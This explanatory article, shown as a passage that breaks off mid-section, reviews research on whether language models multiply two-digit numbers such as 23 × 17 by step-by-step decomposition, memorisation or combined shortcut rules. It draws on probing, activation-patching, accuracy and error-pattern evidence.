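# How language models multiply two-digit numbers: step-by-step decomposition or learned shortcuts

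## What would count as decomposing 23 × 17, and what would count as a shortcut?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely next piece. Many such models complete "23 × 17 =" with 391 without writing out any steps. They learned to do this in training, mostly while learning to continue ordinary text, rather than being programmed with a multiplication routine. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks want to know how the models get the answer. The model might multiply 23 by 7 and by 10 and add the results, as children learn to do at school. It might have memorised the answer. Or it might combine a few rough rules, such as one about the size of the product and one about its last digit, that together rule out every answer except 391.

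Arithmetic suits this kind of research because the candidate methods are long-established and exact, so a researcher can work out beforehand which intermediate numbers each method would produce and then look for them inside the network.

### From 23 × 17 to the next token

Before a model processes text, a separate program splits it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. How numbers are split varies between models. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists PaLM, Qwen and the early Llama models among those with one token per digit, while newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a token for every number of up to three digits. So 391 is one token for Llama 3 and three for Qwen.

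These models are transformers, networks built from a stack of many layers. At every token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers, its running state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as reading from that state and adding something to it. The layer's attention heads move information between positions, so information about the 23 and the 17 can be combined at the equals sign. Its feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each position separately. It computes the values of many units, the MLP neurons, from the state at that position and adds a combination of them back. All these internal numbers are called activations. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, ends with a probability for every token that could come next.

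How a model splits numbers into tokens therefore determines how much of the answer one forward pass must produce. In Llama 3, the pass that ends at the equals sign must produce all of 391. In Qwen, that pass produces only the 3, and two more passes add the 9 and the 1 with the 3 already in context. The first pass still has to account for carries, because the model writes the hundreds digit first and carries move up from the units. In 23 × 17, multiplying the tens digits gives only 2 hundreds, and a carry from the tens column makes it 3.

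In either model, answering at once means that the answer's tokens come immediately after the equals sign. A model can also write a chain of thought first, such as "23 × 7 = 161, 23 × 10 = 230, 161 + 230 = 391". Each token of that working gets its own forward pass, and later passes can read the earlier results from the text. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical and experimental work indicating that the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take internally, a limit that writing out the steps avoids.

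There is also a halfway case. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) uses 12 × 3 to separate a model that gives 36 directly, one that writes 6 + 30 first, and one whose training aims to make it reason through the steps in its internal states without writing them. Evidence about any one of these does not carry over to the others. An ordinary pretrained model may answer 23 × 17 by a quite different route from a small model that saw nothing but multiplication in training, and both may differ from a model that sets out its working. (Commercial systems can also hand the problem to a calculator, in which case there is no puzzle.)

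### Five ways to reach 391

| Procedure | Working for 23 × 17 | Numbers formed on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | look up the pair (23, 17) | none |
| Partial products | 23 × 7 = 161 and 23 × 10 = 230; 161 + 230 = 391 | 161, 230 |
| Digit products | 2 × 1 = 2 hundreds; 2 × 7 + 3 × 1 = 17 tens; 3 × 7 = 21 units; 200 + 170 + 21 = 391 | 2, 14, 3, 21, then 200 and 170 |
| Difference of squares | (20 + 3)(20 − 3) = 20² − 3² = 400 − 9 = 391 | 400, 9 |
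| Size and final digit | roughly 390, and ending in 1 because 3 × 7 = 21 | an estimate, and the digit 1 |

Decomposition means computing partial products or digit products and using them to form the answer. A shortcut is a rule that predicts the answer, or part of it, without carrying out the full procedure.

23 × 17 can be split into partial products in more than one way. Splitting the 17 gives 23 × 7 = 161 and 23 × 10 = 230, while splitting the 23 gives 20 × 17 = 340 and 3 × 17 = 51. Both pairs add up to 391, so an experiment that searches a network only for 161 and 230 would miss the second method. The finest split multiplies individual digits and needs only the single-digit multiplication table and addition. In column form, 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a 1 and carries 2. The tens are 2 × 7 + 3 × 1 = 17, and the carry makes 19, which leaves a 9 and carries 1. The hundreds are 2 × 1 = 2, and the carry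 makes 3.

Because 23 and 17 are equally far from 20, their product can be written as a difference of squares, 20² − 3². Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, include this method among the procedures they study, calling it rounding and compensation and giving the example 49 × 51 = 50² − 1. It works for any two numbers, since their product equals the square of half their sum minus the square of half their difference. A network with a good table of squares could therefore multiply every two-digit pair exactly without forming a partial product. By the definitions above, that would still be a shortcut, even though its answers are exact.

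### How good the estimate has to be

Numbers that end in 1 are ten apart. If a model has the final digit of 23 × 17 and an estimate of the product's size, the estimate must be within about 5 of the true value, or 1.3%, to distinguish 391 from 381 and 401.

None of the obvious estimates gives the correct product, 391. Rounding both factors gives 20 × 20 = 400, and the nearest number with the correct last digit, 1, is 401. Rounding only the 17 gives 460, and rounding only the 23 gives 340.

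For larger products, the margin is a much smaller fraction of the answer. The answer to 97 × 89 is 8,633, and the allowed error of 5 is only 0.06% of that. Rounding to 100 × 90 gives 9,000, which is 367 too high, more than seventy times the allowed error. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that a small Qwen model's wrong answers missed by 1.1% on average, which would be about 95 for this product. The comparison is loose because that figure describes finished answers rather than internal estimates. But a mechanism that gets within 0.06% of 8,633 has already done most of the multiplication, so "estimate" is a poor description of its result.

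A rough estimate of a product's size can often give its first digit. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) suggests that models find the first digit of 592 × 392 by treating it as 600 × 400. That gives 240,000, which has the same first digit as the true product, 232,064. This is a conjecture based on how confident two Llama 2 models were in the correct digits, and the paper did not examine the models' internals. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) reports that Mamba, which is not a transformer, usually gets the first and last digits right on two-digit multiplication even when its answer is wrong. That would fit the conjecture, but a model doing long multiplication could produce the same pattern by making a carry error in the middle.

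More weak rules of this kind can make up for a poor estimate. For example, dividing 23 by 9 leaves a remainder of 5, and dividing 17 by 9 leaves 8. Since 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves 4, the product must also leave 4. Numbers that end in 1 and leave 4 on division by 9 are ninety apart (301, 391, 481), so even the rough estimate of 400 is enough to pick out 391. For 97 × 89, the allowed error in the estimate grows from 5 to 45, or about 0.5% of the product. A serious version of the shortcut hypothesis therefore involves many rules at once, perhaps implemented by heuristic neurons, which respond to simple patterns such as results in a certain range or with a certain remainder. Fourier features, which represent a number as a position on a circle, would be a natural way for a network to represent the remainders.

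### Why a correct answer cannot tell them apart

All five procedures return 391 when carried out correctly, so a list of problems and answers doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Testing more problems narrows down the candidates only where the procedures give different answers, and two-digit multiplication offers few such cases.

The 90 two-digit numbers form 8,100 ordered pairs, or 4,095 if 23 × 17 and 17 × 23 count as one problem. Bolton and colleagues ran all 8,100, but sampled 3,000 of the 810,000 three-digit pairs.

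A complete two-digit table would take up little space. The largest product, 99 × 99 = 9,801, fits in 14 bits, so 4,095 answers come to about 57,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes. A model with two billion parameters could plausibly store that, but whether it does depends on what the training text contained and what the model retained of it. For most pretrained models, nobody outside the company can be sure that a given two-digit problem is new to the model. Someone who trains a small model on multiplication from scratch can hold back some pairs and test on those. Success on the held-back pairs is evidence against a plain table, but it is consistent with partial products, squares and bundles of rules.

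Testing which method a model favors in writing does not help much either. Balter and colleagues gave two Qwen models the openings of worked solutions that used three different methods, and measured how predictable each opening was to each model. Openings that described splitting a factor into place-value parts were the most predictable. This result concerns text that a model would readily write, and Balter and colleagues caution that it does not directly reveal the internal algorithm.

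### What a probe can establish

The simplest way to examine a model's activations is with a linear probe. A researcher runs thousands of multiplication problems through the model, records the activations at some layer, and labels each record with a quantity such as the first factor times the units digit of the second (161 for 23 × 17). The researcher then fits a linear function that predicts the label from the activations. If it predicts well on new problems, that layer encodes the quantity in a linearly accessible form.

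A probe can recover information that the model doesn't use, as Belinkov (2021) pointed out about early probing work in *Probing Classifiers*. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, showed this with a small artificial network in which a probe recovers information that, by construction, plays no causal role. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because, as Barez and colleagues note, it may be there in a form that the probe cannot pick up.

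Probe results are particularly easy to misread in multiplication, because a linear probe can report a partial product that the model never computed. When the second factor is between 10 and 19, the partial product for the units digit equals the full product minus ten times the first factor. For 23 × 17, that is 391 − 230 = 161. Suppose a model has recalled 391 from a table and still represents 23. If both numbers are linearly readable, the probe can do the subtraction itself and report 161 with perfect accuracy. Finding 161 in an early layer, before 391 is readable anywhere, would be more persuasive evidence that the model computed it.

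*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) found a similar gap without examining the models' internals. Training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on two-digit multiplication made them better at identifying the standard partial products, but training them on the partial products first did not help them learn multiplication. The paper concludes that the models got better at recognizing partial products as a by-product of training, not because they used them to calculate. That seems a fair reading, though a model could represent the partial products in a form that only the parts of it that do multiplication can use.

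### What an intervention can establish

To test whether information affects a model's output, researchers have to change that information. The usual technique is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) explains with two sentences. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter reruns the Colosseum sentence but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the corresponding activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards Paris, that activation was enough to cause the shift.

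In arithmetic, a hypothesis about a network's intermediate steps can predict a specific number. Geiger and colleagues use a network that adds three inputs and might first compute the sum of the first two. To test whether a particular location holds that sum, they consider running the network on 1, 2, 3 and replacing the location's contents with those from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the location does hold the sum, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, whereas the correct answers to the two problems are 6 and 15.

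The same test works for 23 × 17. Suppose a researcher suspects that some set of activations holds the partial product 23 × 7 = 161. In a run on 41 × 16, the same activations should then hold 41 × 6 = 246. If the researcher copies them into the 23 × 17 run, a model that adds partial products should answer 246 + 230 = 476. If it instead answers 656, the product of 41 and 16, the copied activations probably carried the whole answer. The choice of the second problem matters. If the researcher copied from 23 × 14, the predicted answer would be 92 + 230 = 322, which is also the answer to 23 × 14, so the experiment could not distinguish a partial product from the full answer.

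Hybrid answers like this do occur, at least for addition. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, give the example of a model computing 347 + 231 = 578. They take the neurons they had linked to the units digit and replace their activations with those from a run on 261 + 512 = 773. The model's answer becomes 573, with only the last digit changed. In practice the swap was less reliable, and for Llama 3 8B it produced the predicted hybrid in 51% of the test pairs.

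Negative results are harder to interpret. If a researcher removes the supposed 161 and the model still answers 391, the model may have had a second copy or another route to the answer, as Barez and colleagues warn. Interventions can also remove the information incompletely or damage related information that the researcher meant to leave alone, as *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) explains. So a drop in accuracy after removing some neurons is modest evidence, because it shows that the neurons mattered but not that they represented 161. The evidence is much stronger if the answer changes to the value the hypothesis predicts, such as 476, across many pairs of problems.

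Researchers can run the same experiment on a model's written working, without access to its activations. They change 161 to 171 in the chain of thought, let the model continue, and check whether it now concludes 401.

### Recall inside decomposition

A model can decompose a multiplication and still rely on memorised facts. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks multiplication into small tasks for a model to learn. The first, multiplying single digits, relies on memorised times tables, and the others are adding carries and extracting digits. Much like a person with pencil and paper, a model that works this way has memorised 3 × 7 but not 23 × 17, so finding memorised digit products inside it would not be evidence against decomposition. It counts as decomposing if it uses the intermediate products to produce the answer. Pan and colleagues make a similar distinction for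 reasoning in general, where a shortcut goes from question to answer without building the intermediate result.

A shortcut can also share steps with long multiplication. The shortcut based on size and final digit needs the last digit of 3 × 7, so a model that uses it might well compute 21. Finding 21 in the activations, even if it controls the last digit of the answer, therefore doesn't distinguish the two hypotheses. The products that cross between the columns, 2 × 7 = 14 and 3 × 1 = 3, are better evidence of decomposition, because long multiplication needs them and the shortcut doesn't. A single model may also switch between methods, recalling 25 × 25, treating 30 × 40 as 3 × 4 with two zeros, and doing something more laborious for 97 × 89. A result for one kind of problem therefore need not hold for the rest of the 8,100.

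## How accurately do models multiply without written steps, and could they have memorised the answers?

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, includes a test on 2,000 multiplications of random numbers below 100. GPT-3 got 29.2% right when the prompt contained a set of solved examples, 27.4% with one example and 19.8% with none. The examples gave only the question ("What is 24 times 42?") and the answer, so the model wrote no steps, and it had no calculator. A smaller version, with 13 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, got fewer than 10% right.

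Much smaller models now do better with less help. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models a bare prompt such as "23 × 17 =" and cut off each reply after ten tokens, which leaves no room for working. The models had no tools. Accuracy falls quickly as the numbers get longer, as the results for Google's Gemma 4 E2B show:

| Digits in the two factors | Problems tested | Gemma 4 E2B, no steps or tools |
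|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | all 8,100 | 40% |
| 2 and 3 | 3,000 | 18% |
| 2 and 4 | 1,000 | 11.6% |
| 3 and 3 | 3,000 | 2.6% |
| 3 and 4 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

Qwen3.5-2B did better, correctly answering 66.6% of the problems up to two digits by two digits. It must have got at least 63% of the two-digit pairs right, even if it answered all 891 smaller problems correctly. On three-digit pairs it scored 26.5%. Models with more parameters were not reliably more accurate. Over the whole set of 16,991 problems, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 60.8%, Qwen3.5-2B scored 56.4% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 25.0%.

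Qwen3.5-2B has room to store a complete two-digit multiplication table, but it gets roughly a third of two-digit problems wrong. A model that had stored the whole table and could look up answers in it would get them all right, so these scores suggest that Qwen3.5-2B doesn't work this way. It may still have memorised part of the table.

### Large models on four-digit numbers

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) cites a 2023 report that GPT-4 struggled with four-digit multiplication without a calculator. Several large models can now do it without writing steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 large models 1,000 random four-digit problems. They say they chose four digits because most models solve over 90% of three-digit problems without reasoning, while five-digit problems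 are too hard for frontier models without a chain of thought.

The researchers turned off each model's reasoning mode, told it to reply with the number alone and showed it ten solved examples. Where the provider allowed it, they also began the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to continue with the number. The models had no calculator.

| Accuracy on four-digit problems, no written steps | Models |
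|---|---|
| Over 90% | Qwen3.5-397B (99.3%), GPT-5.5† (98.5%), Gemini 3 Flash (96.0%), Kimi K2.5 (92.0%) |
| 60% to 80% | Llama 4 Maverick (77.0%), Claude Opus 4.5 (71.8%), DeepSeek V3.2 (70.6%), Qwen3-235B (69.6%), Claude Opus 4.6† (65.7%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (61.0%) |
| Under 50% | GLM-5 (42.2%), GPT-5.2† (33.2%), GLM-4.7 (31.5%) |

A dagger marks the three models whose providers do not let users write the start of the model's reply. Models sometimes write out working despite the instruction, and the researchers discarded those replies. This happens more often on hard problems, so the remaining problems may be easier than average, which would inflate the score.

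Baherwani and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking. In one of their checks, Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% through a commercial service but 90.6% on the same problems when they ran it themselves. Without the ten examples, it scored zero. Ten examples can hardly teach a model four-digit multiplication, so it probably scored zero because of how it replied rather than because it couldn't compute the answers.

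They also tried several prompts on Claude Opus 4.5. Putting a run of the word "pause" between the question and the answer raised accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%, while putting it before the question raised accuracy only to 73.4%. Leaving out the explanation of what the pauses were for made almost no difference (80.8%), and having the model write the pauses itself gave 82.0%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had reported in 2025 that such filler, or repeating the question, helps recent models do mathematics without written steps.

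The pauses contain no information about the factors, so they are not written steps like those in a chain of thought. They do give the model extra token positions at which to process the question, and a benefit from those positions would be easier to explain if the model were calculating the answer than if it were looking it up. But processing the question at those positions cannot fully explain the benefit in every model. On Qwen3-235B, with no solved examples, adding counting numbers raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% when the researchers blocked those positions from reading the question or anything else before them.

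Written reasoning makes a much larger difference on harder problems. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares models at different reasoning settings and counts an answer as right only if its first 15 significant digits are correct. GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek v3.1 got 63.6% with maximal reasoning and 20.2% with none. The results table doesn't include whether the models had tools. Scoring to 15 digits only makes sense for numbers much longer than two digits, so the low scores don't show how accurately models multiply two-digit numbers.

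### 81 million ordered pairs

The 9,000 four-digit numbers make 81 million ordered pairs, or about 40.5 million problems if the order of the factors doesn't matter. A model that gets 99% of a random sample right would presumably get about 80 million of the pairs right. Even GLM-4.7's 31.5% corresponds to about 25 million pairs.

A table of that size would fit in a large model. Each product takes at most 27 bits, so the whole table comes to about 137 megabytes, which is small for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Learning the table would be harder. The training data would have to contain nearly every product, and the model would have to retain them, but ordinary text is unlikely to contain a product like 4,817 × 7,263.

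A developer could add generated arithmetic problems to the training text, but covering 99% of the table with random problems would take nearly 190 million of them, because the later ones would mostly be repeats. A model could probably reach 99% accuracy with far less data by learning a method that works on new pairs. A stored table is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation for the best four-digit scores.

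The argument does not apply to 23 × 17, because it depends on there being an enormous number of possible problems, and there are about 10,000 times fewer two-digit problems than four-digit ones. A model could use a general method for large numbers and recall memorised answers for small ones, much as an adult who knows long multiplication still answers 12 × 12 from memory.

The general method might even use the stored answers. Long multiplication works with two-digit blocks as well as with single digits. To multiply 2,341 by 1,752, split the first number into 23 and 41 and the second into 17 and 52:

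- 23 × 17 = 391, which counts ten-thousands: 3,910,000
- 23 × 52 + 41 × 17 = 1,196 + 697 = 1,893, which counts hundreds: 189,300
- 41 × 52 = 2,132

A model that had memorised the two-digit products could work out 2,341 × 1,752 = 4,101,432 with four look-ups (23 × 17, 23 × 52, 41 × 17 and 41 × 52) and some addition. It would be decomposing the four-digit problem but recalling each two-digit product, so its success on random four-digit numbers would not be evidence that it calculates two-digit products.

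A model can also get part of an answer from memory. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* argues that a model with billions of weights could easily store the information needed for part of a three-digit multiplication. For example, a table of only 100 entries is enough to find the last digit of any product.

### Arithmetic load

The number of digits is a crude measure of difficulty, since 40 × 30 is much easier than 47 × 36. Balter and colleagues use a measure they call arithmetic load, which is the total number of digits in the two factors multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. The factors in 47 × 36 have four digits, all nonzero, so the load is 4 × 4 = 16. The load is 12 for 40 × 36 and 8 for 40 × 30. Two three-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 36, and two four-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 64.

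The load is a rough proxy for the number of operations in long multiplication. A quarter of the load is always at least the number of nonzero digit products. For 47 × 36, both equal four.

For each model, Balter and colleagues fitted a logistic curve that predicts the chance of a correct answer from the load:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × load))

For GPT-4o with problems typed as numerals, a is 7.4068 and b is −0.1398. At 47 × 36 the expression in brackets is 7.4068 − 0.1398 × 16 = 5.17, which gives a probability of 0.994. The same calculation for two other models and two higher loads gives:

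| Model | Load 16 (47 × 36) | Load 36 | Load 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 91.5% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 98.4% | 85.6% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 67.8% |

These values come from fitted curves, not observed scores. The values at load 16 depend heavily on the assumption that the curve is logistic, because accuracy falls mostly at much higher loads.

The figures also don't show how accurately models multiply without written steps. Balter and colleagues do not say they barred such steps in their accuracy tests, and output lengths suggest that at least one model reasoned at length. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to a load of 100, but it produced at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models. It began to fail at a load of about 360, with ten-digit factors.

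Load doesn't help much in predicting which two-digit problems a model will get right. Of the 8,100 pairs, 6,561 contain no zeros and therefore have a load of 16, including both 23 × 17 and 97 × 89. To illustrate how unpredictable models can be, Balter and colleagues describe one that solves 47 × 36 but may fail on 89 × 67, which has the same load. One reason load predicts so little is that it ignores carrying. Bolton and colleagues found that accuracy was higher on problems with no carries, such as 40 × 22, than on problems with several, such as 99 × 55.

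The fall in accuracy is consistent with step-by-step calculation, but a model that had memorised only some of the answers would probably show a similar decline. Balter and colleagues offer a simple explanation of the errors in which a problem takes N operations and each fails independently with probability p. The chance of a correct answer is then (1 − p)^N, which shrinks as N grows. However, the short and round numbers that need fewer operations are also more common in text, so the model would have had more chances to memorise their products.

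### Common numbers and rare ones

The most direct check for memorisation is to search the training text for the test problems. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports such a search for three-digit addition and subtraction. The researchers looked for 2,000 addition problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 in the training data. They found only 2 of 2,000 subtraction problems. The paper concludes that GPT-3 could have memorised only a trivial fraction of the answers.

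That search did not cover multiplication, and its result is weaker evidence against memorisation for two-digit problems. The addition problems came from a million possible pairs, so if 17 in 2,000 is representative, the training text contained about 8,500 of those pairs. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, so a similar number of small multiplication problems could have covered a large share of them.

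A search for exact problems can also miss a broader influence of the training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, looked for such an influence in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Its training text, the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each number occurs in it. They then asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. The model had to answer immediately, without written steps or tools.

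With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplication problems right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of first factors than for the least common tenth. For addition, the gap was 16.8 points and overall accuracy was 88.2%. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points even between 23 and 24, which require the same amount of arithmetic with any given second factor. Even the rare numbers occurred on the order of millions of times.

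This is roughly what one would expect if GPT-J recalled its answers, because a common number appears in more written-out multiplications, giving the model more chances to store the results. But frequent exposure could also improve calculation. A model that has seen 24 more often than 23 may represent 24's size, digits and remainders more accurately. Any method that takes 24 as an input, including adding partial products, would then work better, even for a product the model had never seen.

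Another possible explanation is that common numbers tend to be small or round, and so are easier to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that they may not have eliminated every confounder.

They also counted how often the first factor and the correct answer occurred within a few words of each other. By this measure, the accuracy gap between the most and least common tenths rose to 89.9 points. This fits recall somewhat better, because a written-out multiplication puts those two numbers close together. But 24 and 48 also appear together for reasons unrelated to multiplication, and 24 × 2 is easy by any method.

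Comparing accuracy on common and rare numbers is no longer a useful test for the strongest recent models. A model that solves over 90% of three-digit problems presumably gets nearly all two-digit problems right, which leaves little room for a gap. As Razeghi and colleagues point out, even a gap of zero would not be enough to demonstrate reasoning, since a model that had memorised every answer would show no gap either.

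A more informative comparison would use problems whose factors are equally common and equally easy to multiply, but vary how often the full equation appears in the training text. A model that recalls answers should be more confident on the common equations. If the advantage comes from knowing the individual numbers better, the model should be about equally confident on common and rare equations.

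## What do wrong answers reveal about the method?

On an accuracy score, 371 and 9,000 are equally wrong answers to 23 × 17, but they suggest very different mistakes. The answer 9,000 is far too large, while 371 is wrong only in the tens digit. Someone doing long multiplication would get 371 by working out 3 × 7 = 21, writing the 1 and forgetting to carry the 2. Diagnosing errors this way works fairly well for addition, where *AI-rithmetic* (2026) traces thousands of frontier models' wrong sums to misaligned digits or borderline carries. Multiplication errors are harder to diagnose because quite different methods can produce the same wrong answer.

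### Which digits go wrong

Bolton and colleagues collected many such errors by running their five small models on all 8,100 two-digit pairs and 8,891 smaller and larger problems. The models had to answer immediately. The researchers compared each answer with the correct one digit by digit.

| Model | Correct answers, all 16,991 problems | Wrong tens digits that were correctly odd or even |
|---|---|---|
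| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

To measure the effect of carrying, they grouped the problems by the number of columns with carries: none, one or two, and more than two. Accuracy fell from each group to the next at every problem size except three digits by four, where carry-free problems were too rare to be informative. A model that carries would be expected to produce this pattern, but partial memorisation would produce much the same one, since carry-free problems such as 40 × 22 tend to have small or round factors.

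Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers missed by only 1.1% on average, which Bolton and colleagues take as a sign that the model usually gets the general magnitude right. But their counts suggest that the misses were small largely because the wrong digit was usually the tens digit. The model got 66.6% of the 8,991 problems with factors of up to two digits right, and 2,920 of the roughly 3,000 wrong answers had the wrong tens digit. The average product of two two-digit numbers is about 3,000, so if only the tens digit is wrong, an answer misses by 0.7% when that digit is off by 2 and by 1.3% when it is off by 4. Long multiplication with a fault in the tens column would therefore produce errors as small as those of a good estimate.

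In the same counts, the model got more than 4,400 of the 8,000 larger problems wrong, but it got the tens digit wrong in only 622. That is 8% of the larger problems, compared with 32% of the small ones. Yet the tens digit of a product depends only on the last two digits of each factor, so 523 × 417 = 218,091 has the same tens digit as 23 × 17 = 391. Neither long multiplication nor a rule about final digits explains why the model gets this digit right more often in the longer problems. One possible explanation is that Qwen writes one digit per forward pass, starting from the left, so a longer answer gives it more passes before it reaches the tens digit.

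### Odd and even tens digits

Most surprisingly, when Qwen3.5-2B got a tens digit wrong, it still got the parity (odd or even) right 92.7% of the time. If the correct answer was 391, for example, it would replace the 9 with 1, 3, 5 or 7 much more often than with an even digit. Random guessing would preserve parity 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. A model might favor certain digits, so Bolton and colleagues also calculated the chance rate from each model's own output, but this barely changed the rate for the tens column.

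Accounting for chance makes the parity effect in the units column much smaller. When the model got the units digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity 89.8% of the time. Chance alone would produce a rate of 79.1%, because three quarters of all products are even and the model's final digits are mostly even too.

The other two Qwen models show a weaker effect in the tens column, and Gemma and Llama show none. Tokenization does not seem to be the whole explanation, since Gemma tokenizes numbers digit by digit, as Qwen does, and putting spaces between the digits for Llama did not produce the effect. Bolton and colleagues suggest that Gemma and Llama may be too inaccurate for the effect to appear. That may not be the reason, because Qwen3.5-2B preserved parity in 91% of its 1,670 wrong hundreds digits on three-digit pairs despite solving only 26.5% of those pairs, whereas Gemma solved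 40% of two-digit pairs. Preserving parity is evidently not necessary for accuracy, since Qwen3.5-0.8B got more answers right than the larger Qwen3.5-2B with a much weaker effect.

### The remainder on division by 20

Bolton and colleagues do not draw this consequence from their result, but a model that has the final digit of a product and the parity of its tens digit also has the product's remainder on division by 20. The hundreds and everything above them are multiples of 20, and so is any even number of tens. An odd number of tens leaves a remainder of 10. For 391, the odd 9 leaves 10 and the final digit adds 1, so the remainder is 11. The only three-digit numbers beginning with 3 that have this remainder are 311, 331, 351, 371 and 391.

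The derivation assumes that the final digit is right in the same answers, which a figure for the tens column cannot establish.

A shortcut could find the product's remainder after division by 20 with a small table, because that remainder depends only on the remainders of the factors. For example, 23 leaves 3, 17 leaves 17, and 3 × 17 = 51 leaves 11. The table needs 20 × 20 = 400 entries, compared with 10,000 for the last two digits. The model could then combine the remainder with an estimate of the product's size. The candidates are 20 apart instead of 10, so the rough estimate 20 × 20 = 400 is just close enough, at 9 away from 391 and 11 away from 411. When the estimate was too far off, the model would answer 371 or 411, and the wrong tens digit would always have the correct parity.

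Ordinary slips in long multiplication would not do this. Each slip below affects the tens digit, and the last column gives the share of the resulting errors that would preserve that digit's parity. The percentages come from counting cases across all two-digit factors, not from experiments.

| Slip | Resulting answer to 23 × 17 | Errors that preserve parity |
|---|---|---|
| The carry from the units is one too low or too high | 381 or 401 | 0% |
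| The model mistakes a digit product for its neighbor in the times table (2 × 7 for 2 × 8) | 411 | 44% |
| The model forgets the carry from the units | 371 | 45% |
| The model leaves out one of the two digit products in the tens column (3 × 1) | 361 | 66% |

A mixture of these slips could not reach 92.7%. But a model could still be doing long multiplication if it represented the column totals in an unusual way. Suppose it adds 14, 3 and the carried 2 to get 19, and stores separately that the total is odd and that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. If noise corrupts only the remainder, the model will write 1, 3, 5 or 7 instead of 9. Bolton and colleagues favor a similar explanation, in which the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit. They connect it with Fourier features, which can represent a number's parity separately from its remainders on division by other numbers.

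The three-digit result gives this explanation some support. A rule for remainders on division by 20 would not help with the hundreds digit. To get that digit's parity and the last two digits, a model would need the remainder on division by 200, which requires a different, much larger table. A model that reliably represents the parity of every column total would show the same effect in the tens and the hundreds. Qwen3.5-2B may instead have learned several remainder rules, including the one for division by 20.

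Error sizes could help decide between these explanations. A model with a slightly wrong estimate and the correct remainder should answer 411 about as often as 371, since both are 20 away from the correct answer, 391. A model that gets the tens digit wrong should often answer 311, 331 or 351 but hardly ever 411, because 411 also requires a different hundreds digit.

In either case, the model must combine information from all four digits. The parity of the tens digit in 23 × 17 depends on 2 × 7, 3 × 1 and the carry from 3 × 7. A model that used only the final digits and the approximate size could not get this parity right so consistently.

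Errors in the highest columns look different, with 64% of wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column off by one. These columns contain fewer errors, though, because only the larger problems reach them. Bolton and colleagues attribute the off-by-one errors to carries, as *The Shape of Addition* (2026) does for addition. But a slightly wrong estimate would also produce them. If the answer is 398,000 and the model's estimate is 1% too high, it will write 4 instead of 3 as the first digit.

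### Easy ends and a hard middle

*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, by Chunyuan Deng and colleagues, argues that models learn shortcuts rather than a multiplication algorithm, and its main evidence is the position of the errors. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on between 6,480 and 64,800 multiplications of three- to five-digit numbers. The training problems contained only the question and the answer, with spaces that made each digit a separate token.

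Both models got the first and last digits of the answer right more than 95% of the time, even with the smallest training set. Accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, which is no better than guessing at random, and the dip was deeper for longer factors. Deng and colleagues propose that a model first learns rules that need very few digits of the factors, because these reduce its errors most easily, and later learns rules that combine more digits, so the middle of the answer improves last.

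To test this, they measure how well a few digits of the factors predict one digit of the answer. They keep those few digits, replace all the others with zeros, and multiply. The score is the share of problems in which the resulting product has the right digit in the position being predicted.

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied. In 23 × 17, for example, 3 × 7 is 21, which ends in 1, as does the full product, 391. Multiplying only the last digits therefore gives the correct final digit 100% of the time.

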